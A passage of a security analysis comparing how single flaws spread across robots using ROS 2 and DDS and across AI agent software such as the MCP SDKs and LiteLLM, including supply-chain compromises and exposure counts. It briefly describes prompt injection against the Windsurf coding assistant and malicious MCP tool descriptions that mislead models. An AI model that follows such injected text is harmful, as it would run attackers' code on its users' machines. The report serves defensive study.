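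The table sorts the 13 CVEs (entries in the public vulnerability catalogue) by product and type. The last column gives the number of internet hosts that answered the scan.

| Product | Traffic amplification | Errors in reading network messages | Errors in reading configuration files | Hosts that answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast DDS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 426 |
| Cyclone DDS | 0 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Connext | 1 | 1 | 2 | 65 |
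| OpenDDS | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| CoreDX | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gurum DDS | 0 | 2 | 0 | none listed |

Another 126 hosts ran OpenSplice, which handles RTPS essentially the same way as Cyclone DDS. Eight more ran a product the researchers hadn't known existed.

### The weakness in the standard

ROS 2 has no master, so its programs have to find one another by sending discovery messages. Each message includes an address for replies, and the standard requires the recipient to reply to that address without checking that it belongs to the sender. An attacker who forges the address can make a DDS program send unwanted traffic to a third machine. The replies are larger than the messages that prompt them, so the third machine receives more traffic than the attacker sent.

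Maggi and colleagues measured how much an attacker's traffic grew in four products. Each megabyte became about 33 megabytes with CoreDX, 19 with OpenDDS, 10 with Fast DDS and 2 with Connext. These increases are small for this kind of attack. Memcached, a data-storage program that attackers have misused in the same way, can multiply traffic by more than 10,000. But the networks inside vehicles and robots have much less capacity than the internet, so a smaller flood can delay messages that a machine needs in order to stop. This flaw can cause an outage but doesn't let an attacker give a robot orders.

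The weakness affects several vendors' products because they all followed the same rule in the RTPS standard. *Cybersecurity in the ROS 2 communication middleware*, a post by Alias Robotics to the ROS community, explains that a product could avoid the problem completely only by departing from the standard. Several vendors would not accept that, because they profit from their products working together. Some have limited the traffic instead. Maggi and colleagues agree that a full remedy requires changing RTPS.

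In the same post, Alias Robotics wrote that the weakness affected every DDS product. The catalogue has entries for four of the six, but none for Cyclone DDS or Gurum DDS. The scan gives some support to the wider claim because it relied on the same behaviour. The researchers put the address of their collecting machine in each message and recorded which hosts replied to it, and some of those hosts ran Cyclone DDS.

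CVE counts don't show how much these products have in common. One design weakness appears as four entries, each under a different product, and a reader could easily take them for unrelated mistakes.

DDS had earlier weaknesses of this kind. In 2019, researchers found that its optional security features left some details unencrypted while two programs were setting up a connection. An eavesdropper could learn internal network addresses and product versions, whichever vendor's product was in use. According to Maggi and colleagues, these features don't protect the introductions either, so even a careful operator can't rely on them to stop forged ones. Connext's maker does offer advice on using its secure edition to reduce the amplification problem.

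### Errors in single products

The other nine CVEs describe programming errors. Five concern malformed network messages, which could make OpenDDS shut down or run out of memory and could crash Connext and Gurum DDS. Some errors of this type can also let an attacker run code, which is more likely on small devices because they often lack the random memory placement that Birman and Schneider recommended as a defence. The remaining four concern configuration files. To exploit one, an attacker would have to get a malformed file onto a developer's or operator's machine, so reaching a robot over the network would not be enough.

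These are implementation flaws, and they mostly stay within one product because each vendor wrote its own code for unpacking messages. Flaws in borrowed code can spread further. Gurum DDS reads its configuration files with ezXML, an open-source library that has 16 known vulnerabilities and whose developers appear to have abandoned it by 2010. Some router makers also use ezXML, so a flaw in it could affect their routers and Gurum DDS without affecting the other five DDS products.

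The default DDS product matters most for a typical robot. Fast DDS was the default in the ROS 2 release Foxy, and Cyclone DDS in the later release Galactic. Neither had any of the five errors in reading network messages. The list by Maggi and colleagues is too broad for any individual robot, because it counts all 13 vulnerabilities as affecting ROS 2 on the grounds that ROS 2 uses DDS. A robot running Fast DDS, for example, doesn't contain the faulty code from Gurum DDS. However, Alias Robotics said in its post that it had found serious flaws in Fast DDS that it had not seen elsewhere, though it didn't describe them.

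The researchers also tested how a crash would affect a robot by attacking a small simulated self-driving robot that used OpenDDS. The part of its software that used DDS crashed, and readings from its laser scanner arrived late or not at all, so the robot could no longer detect obstacles in time. They repeated the test on a real TurtleBot3, a small research robot, using Connext and stuffed toys as obstacles. The tests show that a flaw in middleware can have physical consequences, but they involved one robot at a time and products that a ROS 2 builder had to choose deliberately.

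The study also found that one DDS developer had left the system that builds its software open to the internet with the default login. An intruder could have altered the source code, and customers might then have installed it as an ordinary release. Unlike a crash bug, this would have given the intruder a route into every robot that took the new version. The developer never replied to the researchers, but somebody secured the system after a few months. Maggi and colleagues don't report any tampering.

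### How many systems an outsider could reach

The researchers found 643 exposed DDS hosts, in 34 countries and at about 100 organisations. They had expected only a couple that somebody had exposed by mistake, because DDS is meant for local networks. Thirty-five of the hosts never stopped replying after the researchers sent each a single message. All 643 had sent traffic to an address supplied by a stranger, so their number is a better measure of the amplification weakness than a download count.

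The number of hosts found is a poor guide to how many an attacker could crash. Of the products with errors in reading network messages, only Connext and OpenDDS appeared in the results, on a total of 66 hosts. Nineteen of the Connext hosts reported an outdated version. Across all products, 68 hosts did, but most of the others reported no version, so the true number could be higher. The researchers chose not to probe further because some of the hosts might have been controlling physical equipment.

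Many of the hosts may not have been robots. Universities and research centres accounted for 45% of the exposed systems, and private internet providers, a category that can include other kinds of business, for 30%. Some replies apparently came from broadband equipment at a Swedish provider. Alias Robotics nevertheless told Robotics 24/7, a trade publication, that more than 650 devices were vulnerable and that it had seen the flaws in robots owned by NASA, Huawei and Siemens. The published results are grouped by country, vendor and type of organisation, but do not identify which hosts were robots.

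The scan could not detect robots behind a firewall, where most should be, so it cannot show how many robots had a vulnerable product.

### Open Robotics' reply

Open Robotics, the non-profit organisation that maintained ROS, thought Alias Robotics had exaggerated. In an email to Robotics 24/7, it said that vendors had addressed "most or all" of the issues and that nobody had documented an attack that used them. It then went through the CVEs by product:

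- Two were for Cyclone DDS, concerned its configuration files and had patches.
- One was for Fast DDS and concerned network flooding, for which Open Robotics pointed to specific advice.
- Three were for OpenDDS, which ROS 2 did not support.
- Three were for Gurum DDS, which had only community support and few users.
- Four were for Connext, a proprietary product that the ROS community could not repair itself.

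Katherine Scott, Open Robotics' developer advocate, added that she and her colleagues did not understand the reason for a press release about problems that vendors had already dealt with. She said the flaws were in individual vendors' products, not in the core ROS libraries or the DDS specification. She would have preferred an announcement that told users how to update.

Much of this is accurate. None of the 13 CVEs concerns the core ROS libraries, and the scan found one host running OpenDDS and listed none running Gurum DDS. The count probably comes from an earlier list, since it differs slightly from the final one, which has two entries for Gurum DDS and one for CoreDX. Alias Robotics' *Improving the security of Data Distribution Service (DDS) for ROS 2* has a third entry for Gurum DDS, about the abandoned library, and none for CoreDX.

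The point about Connext is weaker. The ROS community can't repair Connext because it is proprietary. That is a reason to ask the vendor for a fix, but it doesn't make a robot that runs Connext any safer. Connext is also in the highest support tier in the May 2026 release of ROS 2. "Most or all" was also generous, since Maggi and colleagues list both Gurum DDS flaws as unpatched and describe the amplification fixes as partial.

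Scott's claim about the specification is wrong. Maggi and colleagues trace the amplification weakness to what the standard requires. In *Multiple Data Distribution Service (DDS) Implementations (Update A)* (2022), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) likewise wrote that one vulnerability "originates within, and affects the implementation of, the DDS standard". Scott may have been thinking of the catalogue, where each entry does belong to a vendor's product. But her account would leave an operator believing that switching vendors would solve the problem.

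Neither Open Robotics nor CISA had evidence that anyone had attacked a robot through these vulnerabilities. CISA also knew of no public tools or instructions for exploiting them, though that alone doesn't rule out an attack.

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who co-founded Alias Robotics and worked on the study, disputed that the matter was closed. He told Robotics 24/7 that his company had been open with the authorities and the community, and that Open Robotics had never contacted it. He said Alias Robotics could still exploit several flaws in ROS 2 Rolling, the development version, because some had no fix and some of the proposed fixes did not work. He didn't say which flaws. Part of his answer is plausible because the repair of the standard is unfinished, but the rest is hard to check.

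### Flaws that put many robots at risk

Later research found clearer examples of one flaw exposing many robots, mostly in a single manufacturer's own software. The best known concerns Unitree, a Chinese company whose robots are popular with researchers partly because they are cheap. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a way to take complete control of four Unitree models over Bluetooth. The flaw was in the feature that connects a new robot to Wi-Fi, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The robots encrypted the setup messages, but the keys were built into the software and had been public since July. The researchers warned that one infected robot could infect others within Bluetooth range, but their published demonstration only rebooted a robot.

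The flaw was in Unitree's own code, not in ROS or DDS. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes it to firmware that the four models share. The problem was worse because every unit of the G1, Unitree's humanoid robot, had the same keys, as Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI*. An attacker who learned the keys once could use them on every G1. Boston Dynamics gives each of its Spot robots separate keys, as Sabouri (2026) notes in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*. Two fleets can therefore have equally uniform software but differ in how many robots an attacker can reach with one stolen key.

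IEEE Spectrum reports that Makris and Finisterre contacted Unitree in May 2025 and that the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they published their findings, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

Other researchers have found similar problems elsewhere in Unitree's products. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) describes ten vulnerabilities in the Go2, a robot dog. They affect its wireless setup, app, links to Unitree's cloud service, AI safeguards and debugging port, all of which are outside DDS. At a December 2025 conference of the CCC, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. The robots did not need to be near one another, because they all relied on the same service.

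DDS plays a part in two of the 2026 cases. *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), a February entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes several versions of the firmware for Unitree's Go2 robot that used Cyclone DDS without authentication. Someone on the same network could send the robot a program, which it would run with full privileges once a user pressed a particular control. Cyclone DDS delivered the message correctly, but Unitree had left the channel open and written software that accepted code from it. Code sent this way could change what the robot's software did, which an ordinary velocity message to a motor node can't do.

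The second case, from August, was a flaw in the G1. Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, found that someone on the robot's network could take control of it by sending DDS messages without logging in and combining them with a mistake in its chatbot software. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) lists an unauthenticated connection to DDS as one of three weaknesses involved. Here too, the manufacturer chose to leave the channel open, although DDS's permissive default made that easy.

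Laflamme also found a longer attack that began over Bluetooth and relied on Unitree's cloud service, which would unlock a robot's key for any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. A compromised G1 could then attack another one nearby. This would be a cascade if it spread through a warehouse, but Paganini (2026) notes in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Laflamme tried it with only two robots in one room. Unitree added the ownership check in July, before Laflamme published.

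The largest numbers come from consumer products. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a researcher found that he could use the digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum to send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. In 24 hours, he saw replies of the kind associated with the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers. He took control of only one other vacuum, which he had bought for the purpose. Shark's manufacturer fixed the problem on its own servers in July, so owners did not have to install anything.

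A weakness at Energize Lab, which makes a talking toy robot called Eiliko, reached further. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko. He also changed what one reporter's robot remembered and said. He believed an attacker could do the same to all 68,000 robots at once, but he did not try it.

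In the Shark and Eiliko cases, a researcher had potential access to a whole fleet because each maker's robots depended on a single online service. ROS 2 robots often share code without sharing a service, so an attacker who finds a flaw in DDS still has to get into one private network after another. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to those online services would be a hosted MCP server or a model gateway, while an SDK is closer to DDS.

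### What the lack of a fleet-wide attack can show

There seems to be no published case in which attackers disabled or hijacked a fleet of robots through ROS 2. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), the Go2's DDS flaw is not in the US catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. In December 2026, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference published a database with 255 records, which describe weaknesses specific to robots rather than actual attacks. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that an attacker could exploit 167 of the weaknesses over a network without logging in or waiting for a user to do anything.

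The lack of reported attacks counts against the strongest form of the monoculture view. Vulnerabilities in DDS products have been publicly known since 2021, and an attack that stopped robots at many companies on the same day would have been hard to keep quiet. This suggests that a common flaw is not enough, and that an attacker also needs access and a motive. It is unclear which of these has been missing. Closed networks may have protected the robots, or criminals may have found easier ways to make money.

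Smaller attacks could have gone unnoticed or unreported. If a robot stops because its DDS software has crashed, its operator may restart it and blame an ordinary bug. A company that discovers an intrusion may prefer not to publish it. An attacker who only wants to watch through a robot's cameras has good reason to keep the robot working.

Five years without a fleet-wide attack through ROS 2 are also weak evidence about how likely such an attack is. If the chance had been 20% each year, independently of the other years, the chance of seeing none in five years would still have been 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 5% a year, it would have been about 77%. The record makes it very unlikely that an attack was close to certain each year, but it is weak evidence for telling a 20% yearly risk from a 5% one. The number of robots worth attacking has also changed over those years.

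## How far flaws in agent protocols and frameworks have reached

Agent middleware is much younger than ROS 2, but attackers have already used it to reach many organisations in a single day. No published attack on ROS 2 has had a comparable reach. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used model gateway, to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records more than 119,000 downloads of those versions before the registry blocked them.

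Other flaws in agent software have produced larger numbers with much less evidence of damage. The numbers measure different things:

- Downloads count how often computers fetched a package, including repeated fetches by automated systems.
- Reachable systems are those an outsider can connect to, whether or not they have the flaw.
- Vulnerable systems contain the flaw and use the affected feature. Researchers usually have to estimate how many there are.
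- Confirmed compromises are systems that somebody actually got into.

### A design shared by the official MCP SDKs

An agent's tool servers often run on the same machine as the agent. To start one, a developer gives the MCP SDK a command, and the SDK runs it. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* argued that this design is dangerous because anyone who can influence the command can make the machine run a program of their choice. OX found the same behaviour in the official SDK for every supported language, including Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. Switching SDKs therefore doesn't help, just as switching DDS vendors didn't remove the weakness in the DDS discovery rule.

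However, a DDS product that followed the standard would answer forged introductions even if its developer made no other mistake. A product built on an MCP SDK is at risk only if its developer lets outsiders influence the command that starts a server. For example, if a company's agent always starts its invoice server with a fixed command, an attacker can't change that command, even though the agent uses the same SDK code as a vulnerable product.

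Many developers had left such an opening. OX made more than 30 reports to software projects and listed ten products with CVEs.

| Product | What an attacker needed | Status in OX's list |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Zero, Fay, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat | Access to the web interface, without a login | Reported |
| GPT Researcher | Access to the web interface | Reported |
| Bisheng | An account, which anyone could register | Patched |
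| LiteLLM | An account | Patched |
| DocsGPT | A position from which to alter its network traffic | Patched |
| Upsonic | A way round its list of approved commands | Warning |
| Windsurf | A text for its AI model to read | Reported |

The same CVE number appears for both Bisheng and Jaaz, probably by mistake, so the ten products have nine numbers between them.

OX reported more than 150 million total downloads of the affected packages, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* calls the download figure plausible but unverified. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running one's own program on somebody else's machine.) The 7,000 servers were reachable, but many may never have let a stranger influence a command.

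The figure of 200,000 servers is an estimated maximum, but some accounts omit that qualification. *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* (Tom's Hardware) has the words "up to" in its text but not in its headline. MCPProxy (2026), which promotes a security layer for MCP, also left them out when it wrote of 200,000 servers at risk.

The strongest evidence is that OX's researchers ran commands on six live production platforms, which shows that the weakness existed in services people were using. They reported no attacks by anyone else, so there are no confirmed compromises unless the researchers' own six tests are counted.

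Counts of public servers can also be too low, because they miss agents that can be attacked on machines closed to outside connections. To crash a robot's DDS software, an attacker has to get a network message to it, which a firewall will usually block. Windsurf, a coding assistant, could be attacked through prompt injection if it merely read a harmful text, even on a laptop that accepted no connections from outside. OX considered Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini-CLI vulnerable as well, but only the attack on Windsurf required no action from the user.

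### Anthropic's reply

OX asked Anthropic several times to change the design. Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". It said the way the SDKs start servers was a secure default and that developers were responsible for checking any input that reached the command. Anthropic updated its security guidance to recommend caution with this kind of connection, according to MCPProxy, but OX's researchers thought that would be ineffective.

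OX wanted the official SDKs to accept only commands from an approved list, or to start only servers that a developer had declared in advance. It argued that either change would protect every product built on the SDKs.

Anthropic's position is reasonable in one respect, because an SDK has to run some program to start a local server and can't determine which programs a developer trusts. A fixed list of allowed programs would also block servers that companies write for themselves. OX's own findings suggest that such a list would not fully solve the problem. Upsonic already had one, and an attacker could bypass it through the options that an approved command accepts.

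But the developers of ten products made the same mistake despite a warning in the documentation, so the mistake was predictable. A stricter default that developers could override would probably have prevented some of these cases. It would also have been easier to deliver than ten separate repairs, which is the main advantage defenders claim for common standards.

OX and Anthropic agree that the SDKs work as intended. They disagree about whether a standard should protect developers from a foreseeable mistake. The answer determines whether this counts as a specification flaw or a series of implementation flaws, and both companies have an interest in it. OX sells security products and released its report together with a feature that detects this pattern, while Anthropic would have to make the change and accept some blame if the specification were at fault.

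It is unclear whether the official SDKs have since adopted either of OX's proposals. The July 2026 changes to MCP's sessions and logins do not affect how an SDK starts a local server.

Attackers look for this kind of software. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes decoy systems set up by Wiz, a cloud security company. Intruders attacked the decoys to run commands, steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Decoys can reveal attackers' activity and aims, but not how many real systems they have entered.

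### The poisoned LiteLLM releases of March 2026

Companies run LiteLLM as a gateway, and developers also build it into other programs as a library. The gateway holds some of the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*).

The attack began with Trivy, an open-source tool that checks software for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of it, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). They also altered nearly all released versions of the add-on that runs Trivy in automated builds.

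LiteLLM used Trivy to scan its own code, and *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three weaknesses in this setup. The company had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, it ran the scanner in the same environment as the rest of its release process, and it kept long-lived publishing credentials there. The malicious scanner could therefore read the credentials, and the attackers used them to upload two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They didn't need to change LiteLLM's public source code, and the company later found no malicious changes in it.

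The campaign had already reached other software by then. Datadog Security Labs traced it from Trivy to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, where a worm used each victim's credentials to infect more packages. The campaign then reached tools from the security company Checkmarx, followed by LiteLLM and a telephone SDK called Telnyx. Under the strict definition of a common-cause failure, this spread from project to project was a cascade. LiteLLM's users had a common-mode failure, because they all received the same malware from the same release.

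The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and installed a back door that let the attackers send more programs. In the first version, it ran when a program used LiteLLM's gateway component, but in the second it ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for an unrelated program.

Credential theft does not fit neatly into the division between outages and hijacks. An infected agent could keep working normally and obey only its owner while the attackers used its keys elsewhere. The attackers would still have those keys after the agent was restarted or the malware was removed.

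#### How long the poisoned versions were available

Published figures for how long the packages were live range from 40 minutes to more than five hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. It also warns anyone who installed LiteLLM without pinning a version between 10:39 and 16:00. The five-hour figure comes from this longer window, which ends when LiteLLM and PyPI had finished deleting the packages. According to NHS Digital, however, the quarantine began at 13:38.

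PyPI operates the registry and imposed the quarantine, so its figure of 2 hours 32 minutes is the most reliable. The order of events also rules out 40 minutes, which would put the quarantine at about 11:19, before anyone had reported the malware. Integrity360 writes that researchers at FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48, after a bug in it crashed their system. PyPI received its first report about ten minutes later.

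#### Who received them

PyPI's figures also allow a rough estimate of how many users took new releases automatically. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute. Over 152 minutes, that comes to roughly 258,000:

119,000 ÷ (1,700 × 152) ≈ 46%

PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version instead of a pinned one. This is a rare measurement of a coupling factor in agent software, but it covers installations, not running agents. An agent installed the week before would have been safe unless something reinstalled it during those two and a half hours.

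Many people who received the malware had never chosen to install LiteLLM. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, lists DSPy, MLflow, CrewAI (a framework for teams of agents), OpenHands (a coding agent) and Arize Phoenix among the tools that could bring in LiteLLM as a dependency. A developer who installed one of these that morning could have received the poisoned version without seeing LiteLLM's name.

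Installations with a pinned version kept using an older release that the attackers hadn't altered. This protected LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package with the gateway and everything it needs. Pinning also holds back repairs, but here it separated the unaffected users of LiteLLM from the affected ones.

#### How many victims

The clearest confirmation came from Mercor, a recruiting company that hires experts to help train AI models. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that the company described itself as one of thousands affected. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and unconfirmed reports said the intruders might have obtained some customers' data. Mercor's statement is good evidence about its own systems, but it is not a count of the others affected.

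In August 2026, researchers published studies of an archive of stolen files. The security company Hudson Rock counted 433,909 files, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. Of these, 118,829 were dumps from build machines, which Hudson Rock tied to 2,488 business domains. Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack might have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines, the automated systems that test and package software. The pipeline estimate nearly equals the total number of files, but most of the files were not dumps from build machines, and one pipeline can produce several files.

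According to CPO Magazine, CloudSEK itself warned that the figures describe "reconstructed exposure" and don't prove that attackers broke into every organisation on the list.

The headline figure of 2,500 organisations is a poor measure of the LiteLLM compromise, because much of the archive can't have come from LiteLLM. SOCRadar found that 95% of the organisations appeared in the data before the poisoned LiteLLM packages existed. Their credentials came from the earlier part of the campaign, which began with Trivy. Only about 125 organisations first appeared after the LiteLLM release. LiteLLM may have had more victims than that, because organisations already on the list could have lost more credentials through it, and the archive may be incomplete.

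The number of organisations compromised by the whole campaign, which investigators blame on the hacking group TeamPCP, is also uncertain. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) puts it at more than 1,000. Australian police charged two men alleged to be members of the group with a combined 14 offences.

### A second attack, through an agent platform

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, but on 21 October 2026 attackers poisoned another release, this time starting from the company's own platform for running agents. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes how the attackers got from that platform to LiteLLM's users.

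The LiteLLM Agent Platform was an experimental system whose agents could propose changes to code on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its software. For this, the company had given the platform a credential belonging to the owner of its entire GitHub organisation, instead of creating a limited account for the agents. Anyone who controlled the platform could therefore control all of the company's code, far more access than the agents needed.

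In May, an employee accidentally published the platform's master key in a configuration file. The company removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the platform and copy the GitHub credential. Using that credential and two engineers' credentials stolen later, the attacker got LiteLLM's own release system to publish a malicious version.

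| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the release reached PyPI | Attackers uploaded it directly | LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published it |
| Time available on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Downloads from PyPI | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker images | Safe | Poisoned |
| Organisations that publicly confirmed a breach | Mercor | None by 26 October |

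After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images so that users could check where they came from. That would have helped against an outsider who uploaded a fake image. It could not help in October, because LiteLLM's own system produced the signature, and a valid signature doesn't show that the software is safe.

Some users who had been safe in March were also exposed. Cornelißen reports that the Docker labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to poisoned images until they were removed that afternoon. These labels move to a new image when the company publishes one, so using them does not pin a version. Earlier numbered versions and the private edition for enterprise customers remained clean.

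*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's finding that, about four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals can run models on a stolen account and leave its owner with the bill. At least some users had therefore had credentials stolen, although no organisation had publicly confirmed a theft.

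A platform that runs many agents needs their credentials, and an intruder who takes over the platform gets all of those credentials. In this case, LiteLLM used the platform internally and did not offer it to customers as a hosted service. The harm reached customers only because one of the platform's credentials also gave access to software they installed.

### Outages without an attacker

LiteLLM also publishes reports on ordinary faults, which show how much a fault's effects depend on what triggers it. In February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, began including optional settings in its requests that some other providers' services did not recognise. LiteLLM's gateway passed them on without checking them. According to LiteLLM, Claude Code requests sent through the gateway to Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's AI services failed for about three hours, while requests to Anthropic's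 own service still worked. The report does not say how many users were affected, but their agents failed at around the same time because they shared both the flaw and the trigger.

A September fault in LiteLLM's gateway had a much narrower effect. In version 1.100.0, the gateway's record of failed requests roughly doubled in size with every retry, so 20 retries would make it about a million times larger. Every installation of that version had the defect, but it caused trouble only if the model provider kept failing while Redis, a separate data store, was unreachable. LiteLLM reports an outage at only one customer, whose gateways ran out of memory repeatedly over three days, with one process reaching 61 gigabytes.

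These cases fit the distinction that Shorthill and colleagues draw between a hidden defect and its trigger. The risk that two companies using the same gateway will fail together depends partly on whether the trigger is local, such as an unreachable data store, or comes from something else they share, such as Claude Code.

A smaller incident in January affected even some users who had stayed on older versions, because pinning a program's version does not freeze the data it loads from elsewhere. LiteLLM installations load a list of model prices from a shared file, and somebody added a badly formatted entry to it. The installations switched to an older copy stored locally, so no model calls failed, but some users could not track the cost of newer models for about 20 minutes.

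### Unsafe code copied between projects

In November 2025, Oligo Security, which sells software that monitors running programs, described an unsafe pattern in several inference servers and named it ShadowMQ. Inference servers run language models and answer the requests that agents send through a gateway. The affected servers all used the messaging library ZeroMQ. They accepted messages over the network without authentication and unpacked them with a Python format that can run code hidden in the data.

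Oligo first noticed it in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack and then found nearly identical code elsewhere. The developers responded in different ways:

| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Switched to a safer data format in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer, safe engine the default in May 2025 |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check on incoming messages in May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Switched to a safer data format in June 2025 |
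| SGLang | Released incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | Remained vulnerable when Oligo published |

Each project had to repair its own code, so eight months passed between the first and last of the four completed fixes. The two unfinished cases also had no CVEs, so an operator searching the public catalogue for known flaws would not have found them.

The evidence for copying is stronger for some projects than for others. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that its developers adapted it from vLLM, and Modular's developers borrowed from both for their server. Oligo Security does not trace Meta's or Nvidia's code to another project. Their programmers may have copied code, or they may have made the same mistake separately because ZeroMQ's Python library offers a convenient function that unpacks messages unsafely. Oligo notes that documentation rarely warns about it.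 If the projects made the mistake independently, writing code from scratch gives less protection than it seems to.

Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections exposed to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. Other programs also use ZeroMQ, so this count doesn't show how many servers were vulnerable. Oligo also listed well-known companies that have adopted SGLang, but adoption doesn't show that any of them left the faulty part open to outsiders. Oligo reported no confirmed attack through ShadowMQ.

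### Tool registries

Developers often find MCP servers through online registries. OX submitted a trial package that stood in for a malicious server to 11 of these registries, and nine accepted it. A malicious server could run harmful code on a developer's machine or mislead the model through its tool descriptions.

The test shows that most of the registries had no effective check at submission, but not that developers would have installed the package. An unknown server in a long list may attract no users, and a registry could still remove it after a complaint. OX tested one of two dangers that PyPI distinguishes, new packages that contain malware, often under names that resemble popular ones. LiteLLM's users suffered the other, malware hidden in a package that people already use.

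PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies partly on outside researchers and users to report malware. It received 13 reports about LiteLLM in March. Because so many developers download software from the same registry, the attackers could reach all of them with one upload. The shared registry also meant that PyPI could stop further downloads for everyone by imposing a quarantine, although it could do nothing about copies people had already installed.

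### Exposure and compromise compared

The cases look very different once the four quantities are separate.

| Case | Downloads | Reachable | Estimated vulnerable | Confirmed compromises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local servers in MCP SDKs | Over 150 million, all affected packages | Over 7,000 public servers | Up to 200,000 | Six platforms, by OX's researchers |
| LiteLLM, March | Over 119,000, poisoned versions only | Did not matter | No reliable figure | Mercor, which said thousands were affected |
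| LiteLLM, October | About 49,000, poisoned version only | Did not matter | No reliable figure | No named organisation, but an attacker tested stolen keys |
| ShadowMQ | No figure | Thousands of connections, many perhaps unrelated | No figure | None reported |
| Trial package in tool registries | No figure | Nine of 11 registries accepted it | No figure | None reported |

Only the two LiteLLM attacks were fleet-scale compromises, and neither affected every installation. The MCP design, ShadowMQ and the registry test were cases of widespread exposure that could lead to compromises, but the published evidence doesn't show a large-scale compromise by attackers. The February fault in LiteLLM caused a shared outage but wasn't an attack.

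The March attack supports the monoculture view's prediction that a failure in one piece of shared software will sometimes harm many unrelated organisations. It also qualifies that prediction, because the attackers took over LiteLLM's distribution channel rather than exploiting a programming mistake in the software. Users' machines fetched the malware themselves, so it made no difference whether an outsider could connect to them.

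A poisoned release can pass through every firewall as an ordinary update, which may help to explain why LiteLLM has had mass compromises and DDS has not. Robotics is also vulnerable to this kind of attack. Maggi and colleagues found an exposed build system that an intruder could have used to poison a DDS product.

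## Do operators use the authentication that middleware offers?

ROS 1 had no authentication for operators to use. Its designers left security out on purpose, according to *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018), a study by Nicholas DeMarinis, Stefanie Tellex and colleagues at Brown University. The designers had no clear picture of the threats and were not security experts. Tellex said in the university's announcement of the study that they "explicitly left security to the end users". Operators who wanted to keep strangers away from a robot had to restrict access through the network, for example by putting the robot behind a firewall or making remote users connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which admits only approved computers.

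### Robots open to the internet

Between December 2017 and January 2018, the Brown team searched the public internet three times for ROS masters. They tried about 3.7 billion addresses, the whole public range of IPv4, the older and still common address system. They kept the machines that accepted a connection on the port a ROS master normally uses, and dropped any that seemed to accept connections on every port. They then checked that the rest answered an ordinary web request with the error message a master would give. They asked for the names of the robot's topics and settings only after this check, and they did not read sensor data or move any robots.

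The three scans found 144, 122 and 102 exposed hosts. These were in 28 countries, and more than 70% were at universities or research institutions. The researchers counted a host as a robot if its topic names pointed to both a sensor and an actuator, such as a motor, and nothing suggested a simulator. That left 19 robots in the first scan, 13 in the second and 12 in the third. Most of the other hosts were simulations, masters with nothing connected to them, or systems that seemed to have only sensors.

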